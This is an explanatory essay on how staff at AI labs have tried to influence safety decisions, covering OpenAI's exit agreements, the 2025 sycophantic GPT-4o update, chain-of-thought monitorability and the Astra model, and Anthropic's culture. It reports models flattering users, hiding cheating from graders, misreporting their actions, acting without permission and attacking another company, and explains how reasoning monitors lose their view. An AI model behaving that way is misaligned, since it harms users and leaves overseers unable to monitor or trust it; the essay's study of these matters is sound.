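On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team. Four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

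The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, whereas much of what worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
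3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had granted most of the non-disparagement request twelve days earlier. In October 2024, Anthropic added a similar promise to its RSP that non-disparagement agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. It also committed to an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the RSP, and OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline. Neither met the request for a channel that also reached regulators and outside experts. By the end of 2024, neither company had promised to protect people who published confidential information as a last resort. New whistleblower laws and speak-up policies came later.

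Only four current OpenAI employees signed the letter, whereas 747 had signed the earlier one for Altman. The two letters aren't directly comparable, because the organisers of the earlier one were trying to sign up the whole company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concluded from the board crisis that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff preferred to work at a conventional startup.

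### Why OpenAI gave way on the contracts

OpenAI gave up very little by dropping the exit agreements. It had never cancelled anyone's vested units, so it lost only the threat of doing so and the silence that threat had secured. Giving Superalignment the promised chips would have taken them away from products and new models, and longer tests could have delayed a launch. This difference explains fairly well why leaders accepted the complaint about exit agreements more readily than the one about safety resources and testing. It doesn't explain why they acted in May 2024, since the clause had existed since 2019 and they could have dropped it at any time with little loss.

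Publicity better explains the timing. When departing employees objected privately, OpenAI resisted. It apologised the day after Vox's first story and released most former employees the day after Vox published the documents. Yet Leike's complaints were just as public, and Kahn's article on the missing computing power appeared that same week. The difference may be that Vox could prove what the contracts said by printing them. OpenAI had never defined the 20%, and outsiders couldn't see how many chips any team was using.

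The number of people affected probably also mattered. Everyone with vested units would leave OpenAI one day, so capabilities staff had the same interest in the contracts as safety staff. By contrast, Superalignment's 25 members were only about 3% of the company's headcount in November 2023, and other researchers had a reason to oppose the team because any chips it gained would have to come from other work. But there is no public record of a staff petition or a mass threat to resign over the exit agreements, so it is hard to say how much pressure the leaders felt from staff.

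An earlier episode suggests that employees can change a company's decision without a personal financial stake. Farrow and Marantz report that in OpenAI's early years, executives discussed getting governments to compete to fund the company. The executives dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a former adviser, thought Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the danger of a war between great powers. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the plan, so the executives might have dropped it anyway.

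All three explanations favour the same complaint, so these events can't separate them completely. Cost and publicity have the most evidence behind them.

### Safety staff and capabilities staff

Most of the people who objected publicly worked on safety or governance. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* described those behind the public warning as "current and former safety employees". Their failure to get more computing power or testing time is therefore poor evidence of what capabilities staff, who can hold up a product, could have done.

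Kokotajlo has the strongest claim to have changed a decision. A less worried person in his job would probably have signed, as everyone before him apparently had, and the agreements might have stayed secret for longer. OpenAI said it was already correcting the paperwork, which makes his influence harder to measure, but it had not told former employees they were free to speak. He had lost faith in the company's leaders, and he succeeded by leaving and talking to a journalist. His success gave people more freedom to criticise OpenAI, but it did not change how the company trained or tested any model.

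Capabilities staff worked at OpenAI throughout this period, and Leike had asked for their help. There is no public record of any of them refusing to work on GPT-4o until the testers had more time, or offering Superalignment some of their own chips. Some may have argued privately for more testing time or more chips for Superalignment, but if so, they had little visible effect on the leaders' decisions about the launch date and computing power.

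## Testers' doubts and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although some employees who had tested it thought something was wrong. The company withdrew the update within days and then explained how it had come to approve it. The release was an ordinary engineering decision, and nobody resigned or organised a petition over it.

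In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was still ChatGPT's default model a year after its hurried launch. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their real interests.

### How OpenAI built the update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it. For each update, staff tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one model.

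Engineers started from a pretrained model and trained it on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by other models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers to a prompt, reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals measured whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Engineers chose the signals and how much each one counted.

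The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included newer training data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.58. An engineer could raise the ratings' share to two-fifths without intending the model to flatter anyone, and the flattering answer would then score higher, at 0.66 to 0.58.

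OpenAI had already relied heavily on people's preferences to train GPT-4o. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted by ziyunli, the Wall Street Journal reported that early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model more.

### How OpenAI approved it

OpenAI tested a finished candidate model in several ways. Offline evaluations measured its performance on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also measured how often models deceived people or made up facts, mainly to track progress. In-house experts spent time talking to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of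 users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for his product team.

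These results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by how many it earned. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably also reward it in a trial, so the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting it.

The other tests were no better placed to catch the sycophancy, which left only the vibe checks. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited flattery, as Fortune pointed out, but the company's approval process included no test for sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process.

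### What the testers noticed

The Model Behavior team, which shaped ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check on HH. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to agree with users in extravagant language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's own account is milder. It says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. It also says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. But they differ on how clear a warning the people approving the launch received,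 which matters because a vague concern is easier to overrule than a specific one.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back HH, which had scored well, because of a few experts' impressions. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote on 2 May. Willison, an independent software developer, thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, blamed the company's excessive focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts.

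The decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The trial covered far more people than the vibe check, and testers may also have had doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine. OpenAI has not published how often that happened, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the testers' doubts were as a warning, or how many harmless updates a stricter rule would have delayed.

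### Five days in use

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about its flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman posted on Tuesday afternoon that all free users were back on the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. HH had therefore been in use for about five days, including roughly three before anyone changed its instructions.

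OpenAI restored a version from late March known as GG. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. In August, the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to agree with users' delusions.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, and three died. These cases concern ChatGPT in general, and HH was in use for only a few days, so blocking it would probably have prevented few of them. Removing GG as well might have prevented more, but the testers' recorded doubts were about HH.

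User complaints led OpenAI to roll back the update in about three days, after testers' impressions had failed to stop its release. As with the exit agreements a year earlier, OpenAI acted quickly once the problem was public and easy to demonstrate, which in this case anyone could do by posting a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible idea.

### The new rule

On 2 May, OpenAI said it would change its safety review so that problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination (making things up), deception, reliability and personality, could block a launch. It promised to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

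Under this rule, an expert's impression could in principle stop a launch. But OpenAI did not say how many testers had to object, or who would decide whether their concern was serious enough. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the gravest dangers, also leaves the final decision to executives, who can approve or reject the safeguards that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends.

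OpenAI came closest to publicly using the new rule in September 2026, when it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something of commercial value.

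Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less honest with users about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had promised to treat certain problems, including deception, as reasons to block a launch, and it did so here. But the model had also done badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, so the researchers had numerical evidence that HH's testers lacked.

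OpenAI had other reasons for caution that month. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after. The company might have held the model back even without the 2025 rule. With HH, the measurements looked good and testers' impressions were the only reason not to launch. There is no public example of OpenAI blocking a launch in that situation, though it may have done so privately.

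That situation may also have become rarer, because testers less often have to rely on a feeling when a lab measures more kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on an earlier model in the same series, has separate sections on hallucinations and on deceptive behaviour towards users.

Two other changes may have affected how much weight testers' judgement carries. In August 2025, OpenAI moved the roughly 14 researchers in Model Behavior into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after pretraining, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. Being closer to the engineers who choose reward signals might help the researchers catch problems earlier, but they also began reporting to the head of a group whose models they might need to criticise. Then in October, Turley told staff that OpenAI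 faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, and daily use was one of the measures that had favoured HH.

### Whether more risk-aware engineers would have helped

It is not publicly known whether the members of Model Behavior worried about catastrophe. They noticed the flattery because they were good at judging a chatbot's tone, and an engineer who worries about AI-designed weapons might have missed it. We can therefore learn more from this case about what an objection can achieve at this stage than about the kind of person who makes one.

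Adding several uneasy testers would probably not have stopped the launch under the old procedure. OpenAI already knew that some of its experts had doubts, but it considered those doubts subjective and gave more weight to the trial results. Still, the procedure didn't force OpenAI to launch, and the company considered holding the update back. A tester who had called the fault sycophancy, collected a dozen bad answers and pointed to the passage in the Model Spec that forbade them would have had a better chance of stopping it. A more cautious person in charge of the launch would also have had a better chance, because the procedure left the decision to that person.

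Risk-aware engineers could have made more of a difference months earlier by building a test for sycophancy. In 2021, a researcher had described the danger of models that pursue human approval, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's tests were still in development when it released HH. An engineer who already took the danger seriously would have been more likely than a typical replacement to finish one in time. A bad score would have given the testers a measurement to set against the A/B results.

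Some people at OpenAI had seen such problems coming. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the company's technology responded to questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika, an app for creating AI companions, use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, though it isn't clear how much the objections contributed. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Five years after that debate, OpenAI's launch process still included no test for sycophancy.

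Measuring a problem doesn't guarantee action either, as a much less serious fault showed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, a safety researcher who had noticed a few of these mentions asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in a check of the model's verbal habits. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI removed the reward signal only months later, after the habit had become much more obvious and training of GPT-5.5 had begun. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

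Goblins are harmless, so a slow response was reasonable. But the researcher's request took almost no effort and turned a personal impression into a figure that colleagues could check. HH's testers needed a similar figure before the launch, and a manager willing to delay the update because of it.

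## Researchers' efforts to keep AI reasoning readable, 2025–2026

Unlike the testers who had doubts about HH, researchers who wanted AI models' reasoning to stay readable got measurements to back up their concerns. They also got a rule that senior people at the labs publicly supported. In September 2026 the measurements got much worse, but OpenAI still released the model.

### Why labs read a model's reasoning

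A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, neural networks that process each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. A long calculation doesn't fit into one pass through the stack, so the model has to use the chain of thought as a kind of working memory, writing down intermediate results and reading them back in. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that on a hard enough task, some of the reasoning must therefore appear in the chain of thought. People can usually follow it because models learn to write from human text.

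Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning before misbehaving. An automated monitor can flag such passages so that the lab can block or examine the action. The written reasoning is an incomplete record, and a model may not need any for an easy task, so Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring only alongside other safeguards. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened, according to a policy expert cited in Kahn (2026), *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*.

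Whether a lab can trust a model's chain of thought depends partly on how it trains the model. In reinforcement learning, a lab can reward only the result or also grade the reasoning. Grading the reasoning can teach a model to hide it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document on a small Google training run whose graders could see the reasoning. In that run, the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Many researchers therefore want labs to leave the contents of the chain of thought alone during training.

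At OpenAI, this rule came from the people who built its reasoning models. Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that his team saw the value of monitoring while developing them. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users to protect it from later pressure to supervise its contents. Hiding it also made it harder for rivals to train their own models on it, which Pachocki calls a secondary reason.

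This is better evidence for the value of risk-aware capabilities staff than the earlier cases, because senior capabilities researchers made the rule and gave a safety reason for it. But the rule was easy to follow at first. Rewarding results was already improving models, and secrecy protected them from being copied, so a less worried team might have started in much the same way. That team would have had less reason to keep graders away from the reasoning once doing so became inconvenient.

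Researchers worried about AI risk also disagreed about which method was safer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Chain of thought monitorability* recalled that many people at OpenAI wanted to reward only results for safety reasons, and thought that perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind had wanted to grade the reasoning steps for the same reasons.

### The 2025 position paper

Tomek Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025 to persuade the whole industry to protect monitorability. It had 41 authors, 22 of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Sutskever endorsed the paper. The two lead authors worked outside the labs, Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at the testing organisation Apollo Research. All the authors spoke for themselves, so the paper did not commit any company to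 anything.

They asked developers to build good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if a model's reasoning became harder to read during training, a lab might go back to an earlier version. It might also reconsider a new network design that let a model reason without writing. They did not ask for a ban on grading the reasoning, because they thought some forms of grading might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

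Labs adopted much of this in ways that left them free to change course. OpenAI introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) publicly released most of the data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, took up the rule itself in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which advised developers not to train chains of thought to "look nice" and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems. Both recommendations begin with "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override them.

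Disclosure was also incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, found that none disclosed all four indicators it proposed. But signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send regulators a report on each model's evaluations, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

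### Grading the reasoning by accident

Engineers can settle most questions of reward design, testing and logging themselves, and they can also get them wrong. In 2026, OpenAI staff built a system to detect whether graders could see a model's chain of thought. They ran it over past training and found that graders could see it in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

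OpenAI investigated the mistake's effects and published its findings. Access to the models' reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Staff also reran the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had seen a draft, judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

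The remaining doubt is about rare events. The affected graders scored 1.5% of the training attempts for another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of those attempts, or 15 in a million of all training attempts, OpenAI's published tests might not have detected the disappearance of those mentions. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the mistake had removed such warning signs at perhaps 3%.

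Nobody had to resign or petition an executive to get the detector built, and there is no sign that leaders resisted publishing the error. A team that didn't care about reading chains of thought would have had little reason to look for the problem. This is probably a fair example of the everyday influence that leaves little public record, although the engineers found the error only after it had affected several models.

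Engineers can also follow the rule perfectly and still lose monitorability. Redwood's reviewer warned that pressure on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning, and that new models may pick up bad habits from the older models whose outputs they train on. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, rewards that don't quite measure what the developers want. The reviewer thought staff or activists would be making a mistake if they concentrated too much on this one rule.

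### OpenAI's Astra model

The architecture of a flagship model is a much bigger decision, and engineers can't settle it among themselves. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) revealed that GPT-6 Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer. In an ordinary Transformer, information passes through each layer once for each piece of text the model writes. In a looped one, a block of layers processes its own output again, so the model does more computation without producing text that people can read. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Many business customers were complaining about the cost of AI at the time.

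Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other labs could copy the technique and take it much further. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from The Information that also mentions concerns inside OpenAI. It isn't publicly known who raised them, or whether they did so before the company settled on the design.

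About four hours after the story broke, Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Depth means the longest series of steps a model can carry out before it has to write something down. For example, if GPT-4 could carry out 100 steps, Astra could carry out at most 200. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried by a doubling, but he feared it would gradually lead to many more loops.

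OpenAI researchers said the company had deliberately limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. If so, concern about monitorability limited what the company did even with a lot of money at stake, and a chief scientist who had supported the rule from the start was in a position to insist on it. But outsiders can't check this explanation. One commentator thought heavily looped models would be hard to train, which could have kept the number of loops low regardless of any safety concerns.

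When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test measured how well models could control the form of their own reasoning, and a low score is reassuring. On chains of thought of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In March, OpenAI had called models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

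OpenAI supported its case for releasing Astra with a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Korbak, who had since joined OpenAI, said that monitors still worked reliably when they had access to both the reasoning and the actions. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that part of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from reading its chains of thought, which had become less informative.

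The company also said that it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were safe, but it did not name the limit. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The position paper had recommended that labs measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account. OpenAI measured it, published the results, said it had taken them into account, and went ahead with the launch. A firm limit agreed before Astra's training would have been much harder to satisfy in this way.

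### Why the reasoning became harder to read

On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining lets them do more without written reasoning. He had said a few days earlier that the decline did not depend on changes in architecture.

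In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki helped supervise, complicated that claim. The researchers measured how much models could do without a chain of thought and how well they could control one, both imperfect substitutes for monitorability. Reinforcement learning and training on data from other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought. Models could do more without one when their base model had lower perplexity or after some architectural changes.

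The Stack had reported that OpenAI was confident architecture had not caused Astra's decline. The November results don't refute this, because an architectural change can matter in general and still have had little effect in one model. But they mean that executives' choice of architecture can make the problem better or worse.

The perplexity result is more awkward for risk-aware capabilities staff. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and reducing it is a large part of a pretraining researcher's job. A researcher can keep all graders from seeing a model's reasoning and argue for monitorability, yet still make models harder to monitor by reducing perplexity. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of this link and urged all frontier labs to publish their own figures, as OpenAI had done.

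Researchers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to be monitorable worked in several settings, including with models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper leaves open how well the gains would survive further training.

### Limits shared between labs

A lab that gives up an efficient architecture alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so some staff wanted the labs to accept a common limit. In the summer of 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, started a forum debate about what that limit should be, titled *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers instead of words. He proposed that labs should use a model internally only if it failed to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it,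 even when researchers tried hard to bring out its abilities. A lab could meet this standard by any method, including better tools for looking inside the network.

One respondent argued that labs should also rule out the architecture itself, because "it is hard to win a fight when the model is trained". By then, the respondent reasoned, many people have worked hard on the model and want to release it, and retraining it would be extremely expensive. Staff would argue over whether the test was fair, and the decision would always lean towards release. The counterargument was that a lab would be more willing to drop a design once there was clear evidence against it. The respondent agreed that evidence would help, but feared it might appear only after several generations of models, when the lab would already depend on the design.

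If that is right, the best time to object is while researchers are still choosing the architecture, before safety staff have a finished model to test. This is a good reason to want risk-aware people on capabilities teams. Those people would still need executives to listen, and they would have little evidence of harm when arguing against a cheaper model.

After the report about Astra, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety cases at OpenAI, publicly called for a commitment by several labs. Their colleague Micah Carroll wanted labs to agree on bounds for monitorability. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, thought coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was a bad strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that the technique was useful for now and that nothing could yet replace it. OpenAI's leaders faced a far less united staff on this question than they had in November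 2023.

Balesni, who had also moved to OpenAI, was already working with people at other companies on commitments to prevent the loss of monitorability. After OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, the three described this work in an October letter to the company's oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that Balesni had discussed the work with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported it. It also says that The Information's article undermined the effort, and that the three were not the article's source. The leak quickly led Pachocki to make a public statement about Astra's depth, but the three thought the leak had made an agreement harder to reach.

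It is hard to tell how much the staff influenced OpenAI's position, because Pachocki wanted much the same thing. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" and called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors or governments could enforce. Staff could draft terms and learn what their counterparts at other companies might accept, but only executives at competing companies could agree to give up an architecture. In their letter, the three were still asking OpenAI to support its employees in seeking such an agreement.

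## Anthropic's staff and its dropped commitment to pause

If risk-aware employees make a lab more careful, the effect should be easiest to see at Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI over safety, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reason.

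Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already tried to restrain a lab from inside when he worked at OpenAI. According to a profile by The Information, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), his safety team worried even before GPT-3's training began that the model might turn out to be AGI. Their fears delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months, but Microsoft still invested and OpenAI trained the model.

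At Anthropic, the insiders worried about AI risk became the leaders, so the attribution problem is especially severe there. Two decisions are more informative than most because they went against what many people thought the company stood for. Anthropic began releasing models that led the field, and in February 2026 it dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

### Hiring for the mission

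Every job candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee. In Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), one applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Interviewers don't follow a complete script, and other applicants remembered a milder question about safety reducing revenue. Two former employees said the question about money hadn't been part of the process before. Posts on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their employers, suggest interviewers were asking it by 2025.

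The interview itself is much older. The Washington Post, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), found that even recruits for back-office jobs had to go through it. A hiring manager described it to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

Candidates can prepare for such questions, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One applicant wrote on Blind that they told the interviewer they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. A well-coached candidate who cares only about money might do better than an honest one who cares about money and safety.

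Even a sincere answer reveals little about whether a candidate would restrain the company. The interviewer learns whether the candidate would accept a decision by Anthropic's leaders to put safety first. To restrain those leaders, an employee would have to act when they want to continue and the employee thinks they should stop. Someone could be quite willing to lose their shares for the mission and still trust Amodei to decide what the mission requires.

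### Arguing with the chief executive

Anthropic's employees have unusually direct access to Amodei's thinking. Every two weeks he gives the whole company a talk staff call a "Dario Vision Quest". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, describes him speaking for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. He also takes questions, and during the week he answers employees and posts his thoughts in a Slack channel. He says he spends a third to 40% of his time on the company's culture.

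Amodei's talks are some evidence that staff opinion matters to him, since a chief executive would be unlikely to spend that much time explaining himself to people whose agreement he didn't need. But the talks also shape that opinion. The Post, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the company, reported that Amodei's talks and writing had established beliefs that people there treated as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. If employees got such views partly from Amodei, their agreement with him doesn't show that they have influenced him.

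Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic in a junior role from late 2022 to spring 2023. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he writes from memory and warns that his experience may not be typical. He found the leadership "very responsive to criticism", but he could not win any of the debates and concluded that he needed better arguments. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models for good, but soon found that others had already made most of those decisions. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours and do those as well.

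Leaders can therefore listen to criticism patiently without changing their plans. One outside critic had a similar worry after talking to other employees, who found Amodei's answers to hard questions in meetings and on Slack compelling. His listeners couldn't easily tell whether he had good answers or was just good at reassuring people.

The Information's profile says Amodei seldom takes advice from outside his inner circle. Investors complained about this. When a director suggested a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, Amodei immediately refused on the grounds that the issue was more existential than that. This independence protects the company's safety decisions from people who mainly want higher profits, but it also limits what an ordinary researcher can achieve by objecting. The other co-founders probably have the best chance of changing Amodei's mind.

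### From forty people to more than five thousand

When Vendrov joined, about forty people worked in Anthropic's office, and even then not all of them had come because they were worried about existential risk. At lunch one day, someone remarked that they all had. A colleague replied that some of them thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it, and there was an awkward pause.

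Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in June 2026 and, according to Nolan, more than 5,000 by late November. If both counts are right, at least half of the November staff had joined since June. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports more than 500 open jobs in August, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Some software engineering jobs offered base salaries of up to $405,000. A source told Axios that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

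Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". A former employee who left in 2026 told The Post that people at Anthropic thought of themselves as the responsible ones, and therefore considered it "responsible to acquire more power". On that account, the safety-conscious culture survived the company's growth and became a reason to keep growing.

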